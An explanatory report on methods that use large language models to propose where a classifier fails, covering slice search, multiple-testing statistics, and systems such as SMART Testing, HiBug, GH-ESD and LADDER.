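# Using large language models to propose where a classifier fails, and how much their proposals cover

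## What is a hypothesis about where a model fails, and why ask a language model for one?

A classifier is a trained model that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels, such as "collapsed lung" or "no collapsed lung" for a chest X-ray. Developers usually judge a classifier by its average accuracy on test data it wasn't trained on, but a good average can hide a group of inputs on which the classifier does badly. For example, doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, which shows up on the X-ray, and some classifiers came to rely on the drain as a sign of the condition. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues point out in *Domino* (2022) that these classifiers make frequent errors on patients without a drain, for whom a missed diagnosis could be fatal.

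Since about 2023, researchers have been asking large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to name groups of this kind for a given classifier, then checking each suggestion against data. The reasons for doing this are mostly statistical.

### Slices, hypotheses and coverage

A slice is the subset of the data that meets some condition. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018) give an example in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, using a classifier that predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They measured its error by log loss, which is zero for perfect predictions and 0.693 for a classifier that gives every case even odds. The loss was 0.35 over all 30,000 people, 0.22 for women, 0.41 for men, and 0.56 for the 400 or so people with a doctorate.

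A slice counts as a failure when its error exceeds the overall error by more than some chosen margin τ:

error(slice) − error(all data) > τ

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) give this as the traditional definition in *GH-ESD*. Chung and colleagues instead compare the slice with the rest of the data, which makes little difference for a small slice but a lot for a large one. Men make up two thirds of the census data, so their loss is only 0.06 above the overall loss but 0.19 above that of women. Chung and colleagues also require a minimum effect size, the difference in loss relative to the spread of the individual losses. For people with a doctorate, the effect size is 0.33, where statisticians call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

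A failure hypothesis is a statement in words that the classifier does worse than average on inputs meeting some condition. An example is "the classifier underperforms on elderly patients". This statement doesn't pick out any rows of data until somebody decides who counts as elderly. Operationalisation turns the words into a rule, such as "age is 72 or over", and the rows that match the rule form a slice.

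The hypothesis space of a task is the set of all failure hypotheses that anyone could propose for it. It is larger than the set of slices that can be defined from a table's columns, because a hypothesis can involve a feature that the data doesn't label. For example, *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) notes that skin-lesion classifiers do worse on darker skin, and one can propose this hypothesis for a collection of photographs with no skin-tone labels. The LLM that writes the hypotheses is the proposer. Its reachable space is the part of the hypothesis space that it would propose in practice, which may be much smaller.

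Diversity is how much the hypotheses in a list differ in meaning. A list containing "elderly patients", "patients over 80" and "pensioners" has little diversity. Coverage is the share of the classifier's real failures that at least one hypothesis in the list describes. Ten hypotheses about ten unrelated groups make a diverse list, but their coverage is zero if the classifier makes no errors on any of those groups.

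Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, define such a measure, the "discovery rate". It is the fraction of true slices that the predicted slices cover. A predicted slice belongs to a true slice if a large enough share of the predicted slice's images fall inside the true one. The predicted slices that belong to a true slice cover it if they together contain enough of its images. For example, "zebras with people" and "zebras without people" can together cover "zebras".

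Measuring what share of a classifier's true failures the proposals cover requires a full list of those failures. Nobody has such a list for a classifier trained on ordinary images, because nobody could check every meaningful subset. Plumb and colleagues avoided this problem by using synthetic pictures of squares, circles and other simple shapes. They deliberately mislabelled chosen combinations in the training data, so they knew where the resulting classifier would fail.

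### Searching the data alone

The older way to look for bad slices is data-only search, which goes through combinations of feature values and reports those with unusually high error, without using what the columns mean. A table with 8 columns and 4 possible values in each has 8 × 4 = 32 slices with one condition. With two conditions, there are 28 pairs of columns and 16 pairs of values for each, which makes 448 slices. With three conditions, there are 56 × 64 = 3,584. That makes 4,064 candidates from a very small table. If a slice may have up to eight conditions, the general formula in *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) gives a total of 390,624. The census data has 15 features. At four values each, it would have about 30,900 slices of up to three conditions, slightly more than the number of people in the data.

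Computing power is only part of the problem, since good algorithms skip most of the computation. Chung and colleagues' Slice Finder starts with single conditions and adds more only to slices it has not already found to be bad. Chen and colleagues discard any slice with fewer than 10 images, along with all the narrower slices within it, because adding a condition can never make a slice larger. They cannot discard slices by accuracy in the same way, because the classifier may be more or less accurate on a narrower slice than on the one that contains it.

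The harder problem is that each slice contains few rows. In a test set of 2,000 rows with evenly spread values, a slice defined by three conditions has about 31 rows. A classifier with a 10% error rate would make about three errors among them, but by chance it will make six or seven in some of the 3,584 slices.

### What many tests do to one result

A significance test asks how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. That probability is the p-value, and by convention a result counts as significant when p is below a level α, usually 0.05. The level is also the rate of false alarms where there is nothing to find. With m independent tests and no real failures, the chance of at least one false alarm is

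1 − (1 − α)^m

If a classifier has no bad slices, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 34% for 8 tests at the 0.05 level and about 99.4% for 100 tests. These figures are only a guide, because they assume independent tests and slices overlap. The expected number of false alarms doesn't depend on independence, and for 4,064 tests it is about 203.

The best-known example is ISIS-2, a medical trial that gave aspirin or a placebo to over 17,000 people with heart attacks. Aspirin reduced deaths within a month from 1,016 to 804. To show how unreliable subgroup results can be, the investigators also split the patients by astrological sign. *Current misconception 3*, a critique of tailoring treatment to subgroup results, reports that among patients with the signs Libra or Gemini there were 150 deaths on aspirin and 147 on placebo, so the drug appeared useless for them. Readers can recognize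 this result as absurd because they know that star signs have no bearing on heart disease, not because of anything in the numbers.

The standard precaution is the Bonferroni correction, which divides α by the number of tests. Suppose a classifier has an overall error rate of 10%, and a slice of 200 points contains 34 errors where the overall rate predicts 20. The standard deviation of the count is √(200 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 4.24, so the slice lies z = 14 / 4.24 ≈ 3.3 standard deviations above expectation. The two-sided p-value is about 0.001. (*FreaAI* (2021), a data-only method for slices of one to three features, uses an exact version of this comparison: it asks how likely so few correct answers would be in a random draw of the same size from the test set.)

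If this slice was one of 10 tested, the threshold is 0.05 / 10 = 0.005 and the slice passes. If it was one of 100, the threshold is 0.0005 and the slice fails with the same 34 errors. The table extends the calculation. Its last column shows roughly how often a fresh sample of 200 points would contain enough errors to pass, if the classifier's true error rate on the slice is 17%.

| Number of tests | Threshold for p | Errors needed in 200 | Chance of detecting a true 17% error rate |
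|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 29 | 85% |
| 10 | 0.005 | 32 | 67% |
| 32 | 0.0016 | 34 | 53% |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 35 | 45% |
| 4,064 | 0.000012 | 39 | 20% |

So a full search with a strict correction would miss this failure four times out of five, even though the classifier makes errors on the slice nearly twice as often as usual. Without the correction, the failure would be mixed in with a couple of hundred false alarms.

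Data-only search can use less conservative corrections than Bonferroni. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false findings among those reported, rather than the chance of even one, so it misses fewer real failures. Slice Finder uses alpha-investing, in which each test draws on a budget of permitted error and each discovery adds to it, so the total number of tests need not be known in advance. These methods ease the trade-off between false alarms and missed failures, but they don't remove it when a search covers thousands of small slices.

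### The case for a short list

In *Context-Aware Testing*, Rauba, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues (2024) conclude that one should test only a few, well-chosen slices, a conclusion that led many to language models. In their example of a prostate cancer classifier, a data-only search will test eye colour, patient number, and the combination of eye colour and height, and each of these tests raises the threshold that the others must pass. A doctor would skip them. An LLM has been trained on a great deal of text about cancer, ageing and hospital records, so Rauba and colleagues use one in place of the doctor to name a few slices where failure is likely before anyone runs a test.

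Similar advice exists for clinical trials. *The hazards of chasing subgroups in neutral stroke trials* recommends choosing a small number of plausible subgroups. It mentions a rule of thumb of only one or two, which it calls perhaps extreme, and cites a stroke trial whose 15 subgroup tests had a more than 50% chance of producing at least one false positive.

With a short list, any slice that is not on it goes untested. The table allows a rough estimate of when that risk is worth taking. For the slice with a 17% error rate, the chance of detection is 67% with ten tests and 20% with the full search, but the 67% applies only if the slice is among the ten. If the proposer names it less than about 30% of the time, the full search is more likely to detect this particular failure, even with the harshest correction. A search restricted to single conditions, with its 32 tests, has a 53% chance without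 any language model. The argument for a proposer is therefore strongest for combinations of conditions, where the number of possible slices grows rapidly, and for failures that no column records. In every case, it depends on how good the proposer's guesses are, which has to be measured.

Ten hypotheses amount to ten tests only if nobody used the errors in the test data to choose them. Someone who looks through 4,000 slices and writes down the worst ten has run 4,000 tests. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) shows how this kind of selection can exaggerate an effect. The audit was of a language model's answers, not a classifier's, but the statistics are the same. On one set of questions about long documents, 20 of 34 candidate properties showed an error gap of at least 10 percentage points. Only one of the 20 passed even an uncorrected significance test, and its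 gap shrank from 36 points to 5 on separate data. The paper's rule is to fix the list before looking at the errors and to check whatever survives on held-out examples.

A short list does not make up for a small dataset either. In their simulations with ten candidates and 80 examples in each half of the data, the procedure confirmed a real 15-point gap less than one time in ten. The gap had to be about 36 points for the procedure to confirm it 80% of the time, so a hypothesis that fails such a test may still be true.

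### Propose, operationalise, test

Methods that use a proposer differ considerably in detail but mostly follow the same procedure. The LLM receives a description of the task, and often some information about the data, and writes a list of failure hypotheses. The method then operationalises each hypothesis, which means turning it into a way to select the examples it describes. For a table, this is a rule over the columns. For images, a second model judges whether each picture fits the description. Finally, a statistical test compares the error on the selected examples, called a slice, with the overall error.

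Rauba and colleagues, whose system for tables is called SMART Testing, give an example from a healthcare dataset. The hypothesis about elderly patients became the rule "age is 72 or over", and accuracy on that slice differed from the average by 19.4 percentage points, with a p-value that rounds to zero. Another hypothesis, that the classifier does worse on patients with several illnesses at once, sounds just as reasonable, but the rule "two or more comorbidities" gave a difference of 2.7 points and a p-value of 0.9. The test is meant to filter out plausible guesses like this that the data don't support. Its result depends on the rule, though. A cut-off of 60 instead of 72 might have given a different result for elderly patients, and trying several cut-offs would add to the number of tests.

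### From clusters to sentences

Slice Finder and its successors worked on tables, where the columns supply the conditions. Images have no columns, so researchers turned to embeddings, the lists of numbers a neural network uses to represent its inputs. Similar inputs have embeddings that are close together, so methods such as GEORGE (2020) and Spotlight looked for regions of the embedding space where errors were dense. A person then had to look at the images in a region and work out what, if anything, they had in common.

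In 2022, Domino added descriptions in words. It used embeddings that place images and text in the same space, grouped the images by position, true label and prediction, and then matched each group to the closest phrase from a large stock. Eyuboglu and colleagues tested it on 1,235 settings in which they already knew the slice where the model did badly, and it correctly identified 36% of these slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. They warned that such a tool could give users a false sense of security about the slices it misses. The phrases from this family of methods were not always much help; Chen and colleagues quote one that reads "a photo of setup by banana".

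From 2023, systems began to reverse the order, starting with words and deriving the slice from them, which at least guaranteed that a reader could understand the slice. AdaVision used GPT models to suggest situations where an image classifier might fail, then retrieved matching pictures. HiBug used them to name attributes for sorting a dataset. Later systems, including SMART Testing and GH-ESD, have the LLM write whole hypotheses.

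Konforti and colleagues object to explanations from an outside language model because such a model has no connection with the inner workings of the classifier under test and may bring its own biases. Their alternative requires a classifier built to predict human-readable concepts first and then the label from those concepts. The objection is strong against claims about why a classifier fails, such as the reasons SMART Testing prints beside its hypotheses. It is weaker against the bare claim that errors are more common among patients aged 72 and over, since anyone with the data can check that claim regardless of its source. The concern about bias is harder to dismiss, because bias can affect which hypotheses the language model proposes, and testing those hypotheses cannot make up for the ones it leaves out.

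## How is a language model prompted to find failures in tabular data?

SMART Testing, the system built by Rauba and colleagues, follows the usual procedure of proposing, operationalising and testing hypotheses, then has an LLM write a report on the results. The paper includes the main prompts. climb, a Python package of data-analysis tools, contains a copy of the code. This copy may differ from the version used in the published experiments, but it clarifies several steps that the paper describes only loosely.

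### What the language model receives

The user writes a short description of the dataset and names the outcome that the classifier predicts. Users can also add requirements in plain words, for example that every slice should involve the patient's age. The program adds the column names and a summary of each column's values. In the climb copy, the summary lists every distinct value if a column has 30 or fewer. For a numeric column with more, it gives the minimum, mean and maximum, and for a text column with more, it only notes that there are too many. The prompt contains no individual rows, so it doesn't grow with the dataset. Rauba and colleagues estimate that generating five hypotheses on their student data with GPT-4 cost about two cents.

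In the paper's notation, the LLM l produces hypotheses H and justifications J from an input s:

(Hᵢ, Jᵢ) ~ l(s), where s = (Cₑ, C_D)

Here Cₑ is whatever the user writes and C_D is the description of the dataset. The LLM writes the whole list of hypotheses in one reply, so each can depend on those before it, even though the formula looks like a series of separate draws.

### Checking whether there is anything to find

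An LLM asked for five hypotheses will normally write five, whatever the columns contain. SMART therefore has an optional feasibility check, which runs before the LLM proposes any hypotheses and uses three prompts. In the first, the LLM gives reasons for and against searching for bad slices in this dataset. It is told to be critical and to miss a real connection rather than propose a weak one. In the second, it criticises and rewrites its answer. Rauba and colleagues added this step because the first answers tended to be too optimistic. For example, an LLM might link annual rainfall to loan default through geography. In the third, the LLM reduces its answer to yes or no, and if the answer is no, the program returns an empty list. This check is probably why SMART reported no slices on an invented dataset of random columns.

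The check gives one answer for the whole table, so a dataset with one relevant column and thirty irrelevant ones will pass. It also tests whether the columns are known to affect the outcome, whereas the search is for groups where the classifier makes more errors. For example, a column recording which clinic entered the data may have no known link to a disease but still identify a group whose records contain many mistakes.

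In the climb copy, the check is off by default, and the climb tool that runs SMART for users also switches it off. When the check is on, the code recognises only the exact replies "yes" and "no". If the LLM writes "No." with a full stop, the reply matches neither, and the program goes on to request hypotheses.

### The request for hypotheses

In their main prompt, Rauba and colleagues ask the LLM which groups might have worse predictions than average and suggest possible reasons: "societal bias in the dataset, insufficient data, other relationships, or others". They repeat the request near the end of the prompt but mention only societal bias as a reason. They don't compare this wording with any other, so it is hard to tell how much of the resulting emphasis on disadvantaged groups comes from the prompt and how much from the LLM.

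The second reason, insufficient data, is difficult for the LLM to apply because the summary lists the values in each column but not how many rows have each value. For example, the summary shows that some students are over 55, but the LLM has to guess how many.

The prompt also includes a warning to look for differences in the classifier's performance, not in the outcomes themselves. If 90% of the patients in some group die, a classifier that predicts death for all of them is right 90% of the time, so predictions can be accurate for a group with a poor prognosis. GPT-3.5 seems to have confused the two on prostate cancer data. It proposed patients with stage 4 cancer on the grounds that their disease was advanced and their treatment options limited, which explains why they die but not why a classifier would predict their outcomes poorly.

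Rauba and colleagues require the LLM to justify each hypothesis so that a domain expert, such as a clinician, can read the reasons, spot biases and notice what is missing. The reasons are useful for this, but they are poor evidence for the hypotheses. The required format puts the group first and the reason second, so the LLM has already chosen a group when it generates the explanation. For the prostate cancer data, GPT-4 proposed patients with high Gleason scores, which indicate aggressive cancer, because such cancers might progress unpredictably. It also proposed patients with low Gleason scores, because slow cancers might be harder to predict. Both could be true if the classifier does best in the middle of the scale. But because the LLM can explain a failure at either end equally easily, its explanations don't help anyone decide which group to test.

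According to the paper's appendix, the LLM then refines its hypotheses over several rounds and re-ranks them by likelihood. The climb copy passes the first list straight to the next step, and refines hypotheses only when a user moves to a new setting, such as when a US hospital wants to use a classifier trained on British patients. The LLM then revises the old list to suit the new description, and criticises and rewrites it twice. These rounds use no new data about the classifier.

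### Five hypotheses about students

The paper's worked example uses records from the Open University, a British distance-learning university. The classifier predicts which students will fail or withdraw from a course. The prompt lists 14 columns, of which eight describe the students and their studies. The other six are a true/false column called "test" and five columns called "group_0" to "group_4". The code in climb adds columns with names like "group_0" to mark which rows belong to which slice, so these five are probably left over from an earlier run. The LLM ignored all six.

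The language model returned five hypotheses, each justified on the grounds that the students in question face some difficulty or difference that the dataset may not adequately capture. A second prompt asks for a specific range for each hypothesis, and a third asks the model to convert the ranges into code.

| Students for whom predictions may be worse | Rule | Students selected |
|---|---|---|
| Those with disabilities | `disability == "Y"` | Everyone recorded as disabled |
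| Those from poorer backgrounds | `imd_band in ["0-30%"]` | Nobody |
| Those with less education | `highest_education in ["Lower Than A Level", "No Formal quals"]` | Everyone below A level, the usual school-leaving exam in England |
| Those who have attempted the course several times | `num_of_prev_attempts > 1` | Those with two or more earlier attempts |
| Those in certain regions | `region in ["North Region", "Wales"]` | Those in 2 of the 13 regions |

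The second rule uses the Index of Multiple Deprivation, a British measure of how poor an area is. The column divides it into ten bands, with values such as "0-10%", "10-20" and "20-30%". The rule selects rows whose value is exactly "0-30%", but no such value exists, so the slice is empty. A correct rule would list the three lowest bands, with the middle one written as "10-20" because the dataset omits the percent sign there. The LLM's prompt included all these values.

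The fourth rule has a less visible fault. It leaves out students taking the course for the second time, who have one previous attempt and so have attempted the course more than once. The code runs without errors and the test gives a p-value, but the p-value applies to a narrower group than the hypothesis describes.

The hypothesis about regions is almost certain to be true, because accuracy will be below average in at least one of 13 regions. It becomes specific only when the LLM picks the North and Wales, and the LLM gives no reason for picking them. If the classifier did well in both, that would not refute the hypothesis as worded.

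### Repairing empty slices

SMART has a repair step for rules that cause an error or select no rows. According to Rauba and colleagues, the program tries every rule on the data, returns those that fail to the LLM with a request for a working version, and repeats this until it gets one. The prompt in the climb copy includes the column's actual values and an instruction to find the closest condition that would work. This should be enough to fix the deprivation rule.

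However, the climb copy checks only the first rule by default. In the student example, this is the disability rule, which already worked, so the deprivation rule would still select no students. The code also accepts a replacement for an empty rule without checking that the new rule selects anyone. Checking every rule would solve these problems, but not the one with previous attempts, where the slice contains students but is the wrong slice.

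### Cut-points from the LLM or from the errors

In the student example, the LLM chose the ranges. Rauba and colleagues let the LLM do this only in a reduced version of SMART, which doesn't select hypotheses by their results on data. In the full version, the LLM supplies the columns and the program works out the cut-points from the classifier's errors.

The program first runs the classifier on the data and marks each row 1 if the prediction was wrong and 0 if it was right. For each hypothesis, it then fits a decision tree to these marks, using only the columns that the hypothesis mentions. A decision tree divides data by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether age is above 72, and picks the questions that best separate the ones from the zeros. In the climb copy, the number of questions in a row can be no greater than the number of columns in the hypothesis. Among the resulting groups,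 the program looks for the one with the largest value of

| error(group) − error(everyone else) |

and requires at least 10 rows on each side.

The two approaches give different rules. In the paper's illustrations, an LLM defines elderly patients as those over 70, while a fitted rule sets the limit at 82.32. A doctor might also say "over 70", and the LLM's rule counts as one test because the LLM chose it without using any errors. The fitted rule will usually show a bigger gap because the program chose it to do so, and part of that gap will be due to luck.

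Luck can play a considerable part when a column contains text, because the climb copy tries every possible set of values. A column with 13 regions has 2¹³ − 1 = 8,191 sets, so a single vague hypothesis about "certain regions" can lead to about twice as many comparisons as the 4,064 in the earlier full search of a small table. The program then computes a p-value on the same data without allowing for the search. In their experiments, Rauba and colleagues deal with this by finding slices on training data and evaluating them on separate test data. The short list of hypotheses loses its statistical advantage if users of the tool don't do the same.

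Fitting the cut-points also means that the test no longer checks the direction of the LLM's hypothesis. In the full version of SMART, the second prompt asks only for the names of the columns in each hypothesis, so "worse for older patients" becomes "age", and the decision tree can return the younger patients. GPT-4's hypotheses about high and low Gleason scores would both become "Gleason score", and the program would delete one as a duplicate. A hypothesis can therefore pass when the data show the opposite of what the LLM wrote, although Rauba and colleagues call this step "self-falsification", after the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that science advances by trying to refute hypotheses. The full version is better understood as a data-only search in which an LLM chooses the columns.

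### The test and the report

The program tests a slice with a bootstrap, which draws random samples from the data, with replacement, to estimate how much accuracy varies by chance. The climb documentation lists a default of 200 samples. A p-value calculated as a share of 200 can only change in steps of 0.005. That step equals the Bonferroni threshold for ten tests, so the test is too coarse for a strict correction across more than ten.

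The paper's procedure keeps the hypotheses with p-values below α and ranks them by significance. The climb copy computes which slices are significant but doesn't use the result. It ranks slices by the size of the accuracy difference and returns the top ten, which favours small slices, where large differences arise most easily by chance.

For the report, an LLM receives the hypotheses with their statistics and writes advice on when the classifier fails and what to know before deploying it. Rauba and colleagues print a sample report on a prostate cancer classifier and American patient records. Its results were as follows. (PSA is a protein that doctors measure in the blood to look for prostate cancer, and conservative management means monitoring the cancer or treating it less aggressively.)

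| Slice | Patients | Difference in accuracy, percentage points | p-value | Hypothesis supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 75 | 4,915 | −5 | 0.00 | Yes |
| PSA below 10 | 7,749 | −1 | 0.00 | Yes |
| Conservative management | 1,456 | −9 | 0.00 | Yes |
| More than two other illnesses | 574 | 0 | 0.94 | No |
| Gleason score of 4 | 94 | +9 | 0.14 | No |

The differences are printed without signs, so the signs here come from another column, which gives the ratio of the slice's accuracy to the overall accuracy. For the Gleason slice that ratio is 1.10, so the classifier was more accurate on these patients than on the rest. The LLM's recommendations nevertheless attribute "decreased performance" to this group, and to patients with more than two other illnesses, for whom there was no difference. They also list the one-point drop for low PSA alongside the nine-point drop for conservative management,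 though the one-point drop is significant only because the slice contains almost half the patients. The recommendations also describe the data as coming from the UK.

Readers of the paper can catch these errors because the table is next to the text, but the climb tool shows its user the hypotheses, rules and recommendations without the table.

### Does the proposer see the classifier's errors?

Rauba and colleagues give conflicting accounts of whether the LLM receives information about the classifier's failures before it proposes hypotheses. In the main text, they write that it receives information about failures on the training data. In one part of the appendix, they add that the dataset description can summarise the rows the classifier got right and wrong, for instance by the mean of each column in the two groups. In another part, they write that SMART generates hypotheses "independently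 of the downstream model", meaning the classifier under test. The printed prompts, including those for the student data, contain no errors and no summary of errors.

The code is consistent with the prompts. In the climb copy, the functions that request hypotheses take the table of features and the user's description, but no predictions or classifier. The climb tool removes the outcome column before it calls SMART and uses the classifier only for the report. The code stores each finished list of hypotheses under the column names alone, so a second request in the same session on a table with the same columns returns the stored list, even if the rows and the user's description are different.

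The decision tree does use the classifier's errors when it fits the cut-points. The main text may be referring to this step, although it places the errors before the hypotheses. Judging by the prompts and the code, the LLM most likely writes its hypotheses without knowing how the classifier has performed.

If so, the hypotheses are about a type of task, and any classifier trained for that task would get much the same list. Suppose someone scrambled the training labels for students in London. The classifier would do badly on those students, but the LLM would be no more likely to mention London. It might still suggest "region", as it did in the student example, but only because LLMs tend to mention region anyway. A search over regions could then find the problem.

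Withholding the errors also has a benefit, because ten hypotheses that the LLM writes without seeing the errors count as only ten tests, as long as the LLM also sets the cut-points. But Rauba and colleagues name both the information about training failures and the test on data as safeguards against the LLM's biases. Without the information about training failures, a group that the LLM overlooks cannot get onto the list.

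More recent work on tables has tried showing the model's errors to the LLM. *From Residuals to Reasons* (Rezaei, 2026) describes MARICL, a system in which LLM agents read the examples where a model's predictions are furthest from the truth. The agents guess what pattern the model has missed, write a correction as code, and improve it over several rounds of written feedback. The corrections improved the original model on all nine datasets in the study. MARICL is designed to repair predictions rather than list bad slices, and Rezaei presents the corrections as readable hypotheses, not validated mechanisms.

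Agents that read the errors could notice the London students even if nothing in the column names pointed to them. They could also be misled more easily, because a model's worst errors include rows where the recorded answer is wrong. Any pattern they find would need testing on examples they haven't read, whereas a list written from column names alone can be tested on all the data the classifier wasn't trained on.

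## How are failures proposed for images and text, which have no named columns?

SMART's proposer works from a table's column names, which photographs don't have. A system for images needs some other text for the LLM to read, and a way to decide which images fit each hypothesis.

Existing systems differ mainly in what they give the LLM. Some provide only a description of the task, while others add descriptions of the images or information about the classifier's errors. This choice limits which failures the LLM can name and affects how much the later test proves.

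### The task description alone

Chen, Li and Xu (*HiBug*, 2023) tested a classifier that decides whether the person in a photo is wearing lipstick. Without mentioning lipstick or errors, they asked ChatGPT one question: "Can you list some attributes to describe human appearance?" ChatGPT replied with a general list that included hair colour, skin tone, age, gender, glasses, beards and tattoos. These attributes are not failure hypotheses, because nothing in the list suggests that the classifier does worse on, for example, people with beards.

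HiBug then uses BLIP, a model that answers questions about images. BLIP finds the possible values of each attribute from a sample of the photos, then assigns one of those values to every photo, so the attributes can serve as columns. HiBug then runs a data-only search, grouping the photos by value or combination of values and reporting the groups with low accuracy. The LLM only chooses the columns, much as in the full version of SMART.

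The results depend on how sensible those columns are. ChatGPT's list for the lipstick task included height and nail polish, which are hard to judge from photos of faces. When the developers of HiBug2 later ran HiBug on photos of people in various poses, the values for height included "1 foot", and those for age included "young", "teens" and "12". Because the age values overlap, two people of the same age can end up in different slices. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that HiBug may miss a failure involving an attribute the language model doesn't propose, so they let users add their own attributes.

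GH-ESD, which Zhang and colleagues developed at Apple, prompts the LLM directly for all possible reasons why a computer vision model might fail at the task. It is mainly used with object detectors, which draw a box around each object they recognise, but it can also treat a whole image as one item, as a classifier does. The prompt lists factors to consider, such as the object's appearance, the background, the image quality and the camera. For each failure, the LLM writes a title, an explanation and short phrases. It marks a phrase "search" if the phrase is specific enough to look for in the images, like "a white cat", and "cluster" if it names a broad attribute, like "cat colors". The "search" phrases immediately become hypotheses, which for a bicycle detector might include "bicycle lying on the ground" and "bicycle at night".

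The task description given to the LLM can hint at where the classifier fails. Waterbirds, a common test of these systems, consists of birds that researchers cut out of photographs and pasted onto pictures of land or water. Most waterbirds in the training data are on water, so classifiers learn to rely on the background. The task description that Zhang and colleagues wrote for Waterbirds mentions that the birds were transferred onto different backgrounds. For another dataset, NICO++, where the known failures come from links between objects and their surroundings, the description lists all six kinds of surroundings. If an LLM proposes "waterbirds on land" after being told about the backgrounds, that is weak evidence that it could have done so from general knowledge. It's still reasonable to give the LLM this information, since developers usually know how they put a dataset together.

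*Classifier-to-Bias* (Guimard, D'Incà and colleagues, 2025) also works without test data. It is for people who have downloaded a classifier and have no labelled images to try it on. From a description of the task, an LLM lists possible biases and writes captions that combine each bias with one of the classifier's labels. For Waterbirds, a caption might be "a waterbird in a forest". A retrieval model then searches a collection for images that match the captions, and the system measures the classifier's accuracy on them.

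The labels in this method come from the captions, so a search mistake can be counted as a classifier error. If the search for "a waterbird in a forest" returns a woodpecker, the classifier will correctly answer "landbird" and the system will count an error. This is most likely with unusual combinations, because the collection may have few real examples of them. A biased classifier would also fail on these combinations, so someone would need to look through the retrieved images to tell search mistakes from classifier errors.

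### Descriptions of the images

Like HiBug, HiBug2 turns photos into a table, but it uses the images to choose the columns. From interviews with engineers, Chen and colleagues concluded that most errors come either from the data, for example because some cases are rare, or from the difficulty of the task, for example because objects are small or partly hidden. They use a different prompt for each. For errors that come from the data, they show a GPT model many pairs of images from the dataset and ask which attributes distinguish them. For difficult tasks, they ask which attributes could make two similar categories hard to tell apart or an object hard to locate. They also ask about the background and the image as a whole, since HiBug's lists mostly described the main object.

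One attribute on the resulting list was whether the picture contained a man-made object, which a person asked to list the features of bears would be unlikely to mention. When Chen and colleagues used BLIP as a bear classifier, it tended to mistake black bears for sloth bears if the picture contained something man-made, such as the iron fence of a zoo.

The GPT model then tags every image for each attribute, such as "white" for colour, with "not visible" as an option. The request for each image takes about six seconds, and 10,000 images take roughly half an hour with 50 requests running at once. HiBug2 then searches the combinations of tags and reports any slice that has at least 10 images and accuracy more than 20 percentage points below the overall figure.

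For a small classifier of five kinds of bear, counting teddy bears as one, HiBug2 reported 1,086 slices, each defined by three attributes. Many will be the same weakness under different descriptions. When Chen and colleagues retrained the classifier on more photos of white, sitting teddy bears, accuracy also rose slightly on slices that shared one of those tags. Other slices may be due to chance, because HiBug2 has no significance test. The classifier is right about 78% of the time, so by chance it would get five or fewer images right in about 5% of ten-image slices, and HiBug2 would report those slices.

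HiBug2 also proposes slices that the test data may not contain. In one method, GPT is given the full list of attributes and tags, but no information about the classifier, and picks combinations that are likely to cause errors. The other method starts from a slice where the classifier is already known to do badly and replaces one tag with the most similar alternative. For instance, if the classifier fails on white teddy bears, it might also fail on cream ones.

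GH-ESD uses images differently, starting from the phrases that the LLM marked "cluster". A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text together, captions a sample of the images, focusing on one attribute at a time. An LLM reduces each caption to a value, such as "handstand" for a person's activity, and merges values with the same meaning. Finally, the LLM is instructed to turn each value into a phrase that could be used to search for images, without changing its meaning.

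These phrases describe what the dataset contains, and there is no reason to expect failures on them before the test. The attributes still come from the LLM's first answer, so the captions can reveal an unexpected value but not an unexpected attribute. If the LLM had not listed "nearby objects" as an attribute, no caption would be about fences. HiBug2's image pairs don't have this limitation, but neither system shows its proposer which images the model under test got wrong.

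### Traces of the classifier's errors

A straightforward way to use a classifier's errors is to describe the images it misclassified and look for what the descriptions have in common. *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (2023) introduced Bias-to-Text, which does this by extracting keywords from the descriptions. For a classifier that mistook ants for bees, one keyword was "flower", which suggests that the classifier associates flowers with bees.

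Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *LADDER*, use the classifier's internal representation of the images. Before a neural network picks a label, it turns the image X into a list of numbers, Φ(X). These numbers have no labels of their own, so Ghosh and colleagues translate them into the embedding space of CLIP, a model that places images and sentences in the same space. The translation π is a linear function:

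π(Φ(X)) = WᵀΦ(X) + b

They choose the weights W and the constants b so that, over the training images, the result is as close as possible to CLIP's own embedding of each image. Then, for one class at a time, they take the average over the images that the classifier got right and subtract the average over those it got wrong:

Δ = mean of π(Φ(X)) over correct images − mean of π(Φ(X)) over misclassified images

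Features equally common in both groups cancel out. Suppose the space has only two dimensions, one for water and one for how much the animal looks like a duck. If correctly classified waterbirds average (0.8, 0.5) and misclassified ones average (0.2, 0.5), then Δ = (0.6, 0), which leaves only water.

LADDER then looks for sentences whose CLIP embeddings point in the same direction as Δ. It scores each sentence t by the dot product Δ · Ψ(t), where Ψ(t) is the sentence's embedding. In the example, a sentence about a duck on the sea, with embedding (0.9, 0.4), scores 0.54, while one about a duck in a forest, with embedding (0.1, 0.4), scores 0.06. LADDER keeps the top 200 sentences for ordinary photos and the top 100 for medical images.

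For waterbirds, the retrieved sentences describe a gull on a dock with boats behind it, a duck swimming in the ocean, and a gull catching a fish. For landbirds, all five sentences that Ghosh and colleagues print mention a bamboo forest. For X-rays of collapsed lungs, several sentences mention chest tubes, matching the failure described at the start of this report.

GPT-4o then reads the sentences, without seeing any images, and infers which attributes the classifier depends on. For landbirds, it proposed a bamboo forest, the colour yellow, perching on a branch, perching on top of a tree, and flying. Ghosh and colleagues keep words such as "water", "background" and "tube" out of the instructions, so any mention of them must come from the retrieved sentences or from GPT-4o. For each attribute, GPT-4o also writes five sentences describing images that have it, such as "A bird flying through a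 bamboo forest".

LADDER uses the average embedding of these five sentences, v, to score every image in the class:

s(X) = π(Φ(X)) · v

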